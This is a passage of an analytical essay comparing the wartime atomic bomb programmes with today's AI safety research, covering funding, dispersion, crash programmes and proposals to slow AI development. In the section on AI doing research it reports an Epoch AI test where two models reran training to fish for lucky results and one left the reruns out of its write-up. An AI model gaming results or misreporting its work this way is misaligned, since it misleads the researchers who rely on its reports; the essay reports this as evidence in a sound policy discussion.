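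The project still had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943. According to the head of the Soviet programme, the uranium his country took from Germany in 1945 brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The first Soviet pile, which Reed says was based on a stolen Hanford design, did not run until the end of 1946.

After Hiroshima the Soviet government immediately expanded its work on the bomb. It knew that a bomb was possible, had detailed American secrets and was no longer at war, and it still did not test one until 1949, four years later. The country was poor and badly damaged, so a richer one might have been faster. But Germany in 1940 would also have had about four years to build a bomb by 1944, and it would have had to do so while fighting a war and without American secrets, which makes a German bomb by then look even less likely.

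### What so few cases can establish

Ord calls the wartime programmes something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers attempted the same thing. The fifth was Japan, where about a hundred researchers worked on uranium, but the project was not a high priority because materials were scarce. Ord warns that chance played a part and that a second attempt might have turned out differently.

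Eight conditions are too many to test with five programmes and one success. The list comes from studying the programme that succeeded, which makes it easy to mistake something the Americans happened to have for something they needed. The Americans had all eight conditions at once, so nobody can say how the Manhattan Project would have gone with Groves but without DuPont, or with only one way of enriching uranium. The United States also had by far the largest economy, and that alone might explain why it was the only country to finish in time.

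The British, American and Soviet programmes are not independent cases. The British study helped to start the American programme, the two later merged, and Soviet spies copied from both. Comparing the American project with its own earlier years is more reliable, because the country and many of the people stayed the same. In two years, the early project produced very little, even though it had excellent physicists, the president had been warned, and the country was safe from attack.

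The list also applies much more to the bomb than to the pile. Up to September 1942, eleven weeks before Fermi's chain reaction, the United States had spent only 15 million dollars on the whole programme. CP-1 needed one strong group in one place, first claim on a good manufacturer's graphite, and someone willing to order hundreds of tonnes of it before knowing that the pile would work, but it did not need Hanford or Oak Ridge. The German pile builders had none of those three things, which would have cost far less than a bomb.

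## Do the lessons carry over to AI safety research?

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Some try to train the right aims into a model (alignment). Others study what goes on inside models (interpretability), test them for dangerous abilities (evaluations), or look for ways to supervise work that people cannot easily check. A neighbouring field, AI governance, deals with laws, standards and company rules.

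The field is small and scattered. In September 2025 the equivalent of about 620 people worked full-time on technical research, in some 68 organisations, and about 490 more worked on governance and advocacy. The technical groups averaged nine people, and more than half had five or fewer. They included teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models, as well as university groups and independent institutes such as METR, which measures what models can do. The largest was the British government's AI Security Institute, with about 50 technical staff. These rough figures are probably too low, because they leave out academics who work on safety without using the label, and many Chinese groups.

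Conference papers suggest that AI safety research extends beyond dedicated safety organisations and funders. In 2026, two of the leading machine-learning conferences accepted 999 papers on AI safety, 8.3 per cent of their total. In 2019, those two conferences and a third accepted nine between them. Only about one in six of the 2026 papers had an identifiable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

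Funding is growing faster than staff. Manifund, a funding platform, lists $409 million from the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, in 2025, and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Together, the main donors gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give between $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. These figures exclude what AI companies and governments spend on their own teams.

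AI safety research is well funded compared with the German project. The Uranium Club cost about $24 to $48 million in today's dollars over six years, between a thousandth and a five-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's roughly $24 billion. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that a single institute raised about as much in one year.

### The bomb as a model

Ord treats the bomb as a reference case for AI and other technologies that could change the world. He notes, however, that the world is not on the brink of total war, that AI is not in itself a weapon, and that companies may compete where governments did in the 1940s. He suggests reading the history as another traveller's account of "a nearby land" rather than as a map.

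*Industrializing a small field* draws a more practical lesson from Vannevar Bush, who recruited the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It argues that safety funders should recruit senior people as he did, rather than wait for applications as they do now. For instance, researchers who study how to verify agreements about AI have borrowed an idea that the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell published in 2010. The essay found no public sign that any safety funder had offered the two cryptographers money to do more work.

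The most ambitious proposal is the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). It would compel the leading companies to cooperate on safety under government officials, move the riskiest training into government data centres cut off from the internet, and open large models to outside researchers.

None of the three bases its argument on the German project. The comparisons with Germany below are inferences from the wartime history, and these writers might not accept them.

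### Dispersion without secrecy

Dispersion hurt the Germans mainly through the army's secrecy and the division of scarce heavy water between rival groups.

AI safety researchers outside the companies mostly publish, so a group in one city can read another's results within days of their release. Research inside the companies is less open. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it had to leave out, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. German physicists had no such table, and often could not know which reports the army was withholding.

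The scarce inputs in AI safety research are computing power, access to models and experienced researchers. Many safety experiments need only a small or openly available model, so dozens of groups can run them in parallel, as Diebner and Heisenberg could each test a different shape of uranium. But some behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, and the companies that develop those models control access to them, so merging all the small institutes would not give them access.

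The Foundation for American Innovation described this problem in 2023, writing that few researchers had unrestricted access to large models and fewer still had the computing power to test them thoroughly. One remedy is to put outsiders inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with embedded evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. He wants the law to require this of every leading developer. The German equivalent would have been to let Harteck's people take measurements in Heisenberg's tank, which would have helped them more than a small supply of uranium oxide of their own.

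Experienced researchers are harder to share. Boyd Kane reports, in an essay that *Industrializing a small field* lists as related reading, that fellowship programmes reject more than 95 per cent of qualified applicants because they have too few mentors. Dispersion may do damage here, because every new institute needs a director, and raising money and hiring staff leave that director less time to supervise research.

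Extra money will not fix this quickly. Ord points out that the Manhattan Project employed about a thousandth of the American population at its peak. The same share today would be about 340,000 people, some 300 times the size of the safety field as counted in 2025. But many of the wartime workers built and ran plants, and Groves could hire people for that within months. Safety research has little work of this kind. Its best source of experienced people may be the AI companies' capability teams, which make models more powerful. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, reads Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety.

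### No critical mass to calculate

Frisch and Peierls told the British government how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and the MAUD Committee added what it would cost and when it could be ready. AI safety has no comparable document. Ord drew a diagram of everything an atomic bomb required, showing which steps were essential and which were alternatives, and he suggests that similar diagrams could help with other technologies. AI safety researchers would find it hard to agree on such a diagram. Some might mark interpretability as essential, others as one option among several.

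They also disagree about how long the work will take. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Earlier in the autumn, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He does not think anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, even with AI's help. He thinks very low risk requires many years of slower development.

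The American panel of 1941 was also very unsure how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. But its members agreed on what they were estimating and knew measuring a sample would narrow the range. On AI, METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

This difference is a strong argument against a crash programme. Compton could set dates for the plutonium work because everyone would recognise a working pile or a bomb that exploded. A safety method has to work on systems more capable than any it has been tried on, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere, so even a long run of good results leaves some doubt about whether the method works.

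That is no reason to wait for certainty before spending money, as the German army mistakenly did in December 1941, and donors have already committed hundreds of millions of dollars without proof that any approach will work. But it does suggest using crash methods for the parts of the problem that have a recognisable end, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, or getting evaluators into every leading company. An official can give such work a budget and a deadline, but nobody could say for sure whether an order to "solve alignment by 2028" had been carried out.

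### Whom can officials believe?

AI researchers have been much more outspoken than Speer's physicists, who had good reasons to be vague. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, were among them. The statement deserves some weight because slower development would probably cost the signatories' employers money.

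An official still faces the harder question of what to do next. Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Both know the technology well, so an official without technical training cannot choose between them by comparing credentials.

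Bush had the same difficulty with uranium and responded by asking for more opinions, from engineers as well as physicists. Governments now have some people who could give such opinions on AI. The technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute is about five times the size of Diebner's section at the Army Ordnance Office, and bodies like METR can provide a second opinion from outside government.

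It is less clear how independent that second opinion can be. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to produce this important estimate.

Money creates a second kind of dependence. TNW, a technology news site, cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about 370 billion dollars in philanthropic assets, enough for some 37 billion a year in gifts to all causes. TNW concludes that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on what AI companies are worth. The Uranium Club's members owed their exemption from the front to the army, which made them slow to criticise. An institute that depends on gifts of Anthropic shares is in a much milder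 version of that position, but its director would still be aware that a harsh report could lower the value of those shares.

### Do negative results get a second look?

Bothe's conclusion about carbon stood partly because Hanle's correction apparently never reached him. Open publication makes that less likely in AI safety, since anyone who doubts a result can repeat the experiment and post what they find. But people may not do so, because a new method earns a researcher more credit than repeating somebody else's failure, and a group of five can spare few people to check an idea that everyone has dropped. It is hard to tell how often promising approaches have disappeared this way, because abandoned work leaves little record.

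AI agents may make the problem worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research institute Epoch AI in which agents tried to match a recent training method called SDPO, where a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The published method was probably in the training data of one of the agents, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The agent began to build SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. Because SDPO had already been published, it was clear that the agent had dropped a technique that works. If nobody had known that SDPO works, the record would have shown only that it failed.

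When a negative result closes off a whole line of work, as Bothe's did for carbon of any purity, funders could pay a second group to check whether the result had an overlooked cause, like the boron in Bothe's graphite. The German case suggests this would be an inexpensive precaution.

### Arguments against a crash programme

A central authority can also keep a project on the wrong approach. Ord gives the example of the gas centrifuge. He says the wartime American and Soviet teams settled too quickly on one basic design and then only adjusted it, and both programmes went on to other methods. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes and existing engineering, and the result was about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. Germany's best pile geometry also came from a group that did not have to follow Heisenberg's advice.

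Choosing a method early is risky when researchers don't know which ones will work. The Foundation for American Innovation partly accepts this, and says that independent safety organisations should help set a crash programme's priorities or even run it. The wartime Americans reduced the risk by taking several methods towards production at once. A safety programme could do the same, but it would then look much like the present field with more money and better access to models.

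The Allies also raced against a German bomb programme that did not exist. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist on the project to resign after learning, in late 1944, that there was no German bomb to deter. American analysts made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when the air force and the CIA thought the Soviet Union might soon have several hundred long-range missiles. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. In both cases, fear of a rival sped up the development of a dangerous weapon, and the people who pressed for speed were sincere.

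China is now the rival in such arguments. It is a less imaginary rival than Germany was, because Chinese companies do build advanced models, and Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind the American leaders. Outsiders can test the models those companies release, which gives much better evidence than the Allies had about Germany. But these tests can't show whether the Chinese government intends to race for superintelligence, and a sprint would be based on the belief that it does.

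The danger of a mistaken race applies mostly to crash programmes for more capable AI. A government that rushed to build superintelligence because of a race that was not happening would have created the danger itself, while one that funded a large safety programme against a risk that turned out to be small would have wasted money.

Some proposals combine safety research with building more powerful models. The Foundation for American Innovation's plan has safety in its title, but it would also have the government spend several billion dollars training models far more powerful than companies could then justify paying for, including some that might be dangerous. Researchers would study them in a secure laboratory years before such systems reached the market. Studying a hazard this way first has some merit, but the models would still exist, and so would the knowledge of how to build them. That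 knowledge could leak despite tight security, as it did when Soviet spies got a great deal of information out of Los Alamos, which was about as well guarded as a laboratory could be.

### When AI does the research

The wartime programmes could speed up only by adding people, money and materials, but AI safety research might also speed up by having AI models do some of the work.

AI models are improving very quickly at work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) found that the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts was doubling about every 3.6 months, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had reached up to 27 hours.

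Models' judgement is improving more slowly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's other tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Epoch AI tested models on a whole research project. Owen and Bye gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on a graphics processor and asked them to invent a training technique. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, whose gains Epoch used for comparison. Sol's method reached 35 per cent of those gains on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, though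 their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, so the researchers had to check every result themselves.

This is one test with one target method, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The models are already useful for more ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave them the institute's regular tasks, from graphic design to planning research projects, and the two best models scored 65 per cent on average.

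The effect on safety depends on which kind of research speeds up more. A computer can score the results of work to make a model better at coding or mathematics. Much safety research is also programming and running experiments, and it will go faster. But somebody still has to devise a test that a clever model cannot game, or decide whether an argument that a system is safe holds up, and METR's results suggest that models are weakest at this sort of work. If so, AI labour could bring dangerous systems forward by more than it brings forward the means of controlling them.

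There may not be much time for the balance to change. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. After reading this, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous".

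### Slowing development instead

Safety researchers need their work to be ready before a dangerous system is, so delaying the system helps them as much as finishing early. The Allies tried to speed up their own project and delay Germany's, building piles while saboteurs destroyed German heavy water. They had little prospect of persuading Germany to wait. A few AI companies do much of the safety research and also build the systems that make it urgent, so they could choose to slow down.

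Anthropic has begun, on a small scale, to delay training for the sake of safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

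In Lifland's forecasting model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold.

Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better new model to improve the next generation, and Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table shows its results alongside Lifland's for two earlier milestones.

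| Waiting period for each new model | AI automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's figures) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Making researchers wait to use each new model has a larger effect than postponing a single training run, because the delays add up. The effect is still limited, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from versions of one group's forecasting model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

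The figure of 2 to 3 days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. It leaves out what Anthropic's staff do with the six weeks. If they use that time to make the model weights much harder to steal, the delay will have helped more than the forecast suggests. But the delay adds very little time for research. Even the 60-day wait gains only about a third of a year, and Amodei himself speaks of needing one or two years.

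The AI Futures Project wants a far longer delay. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making the companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). No single company could do that. *Pacing the Frontier* points out that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Lifland thinks the American lead over China is much too short for the years of delay he considers necessary. His plan therefore depends on an agreement between governments, which could take years to negotiate.
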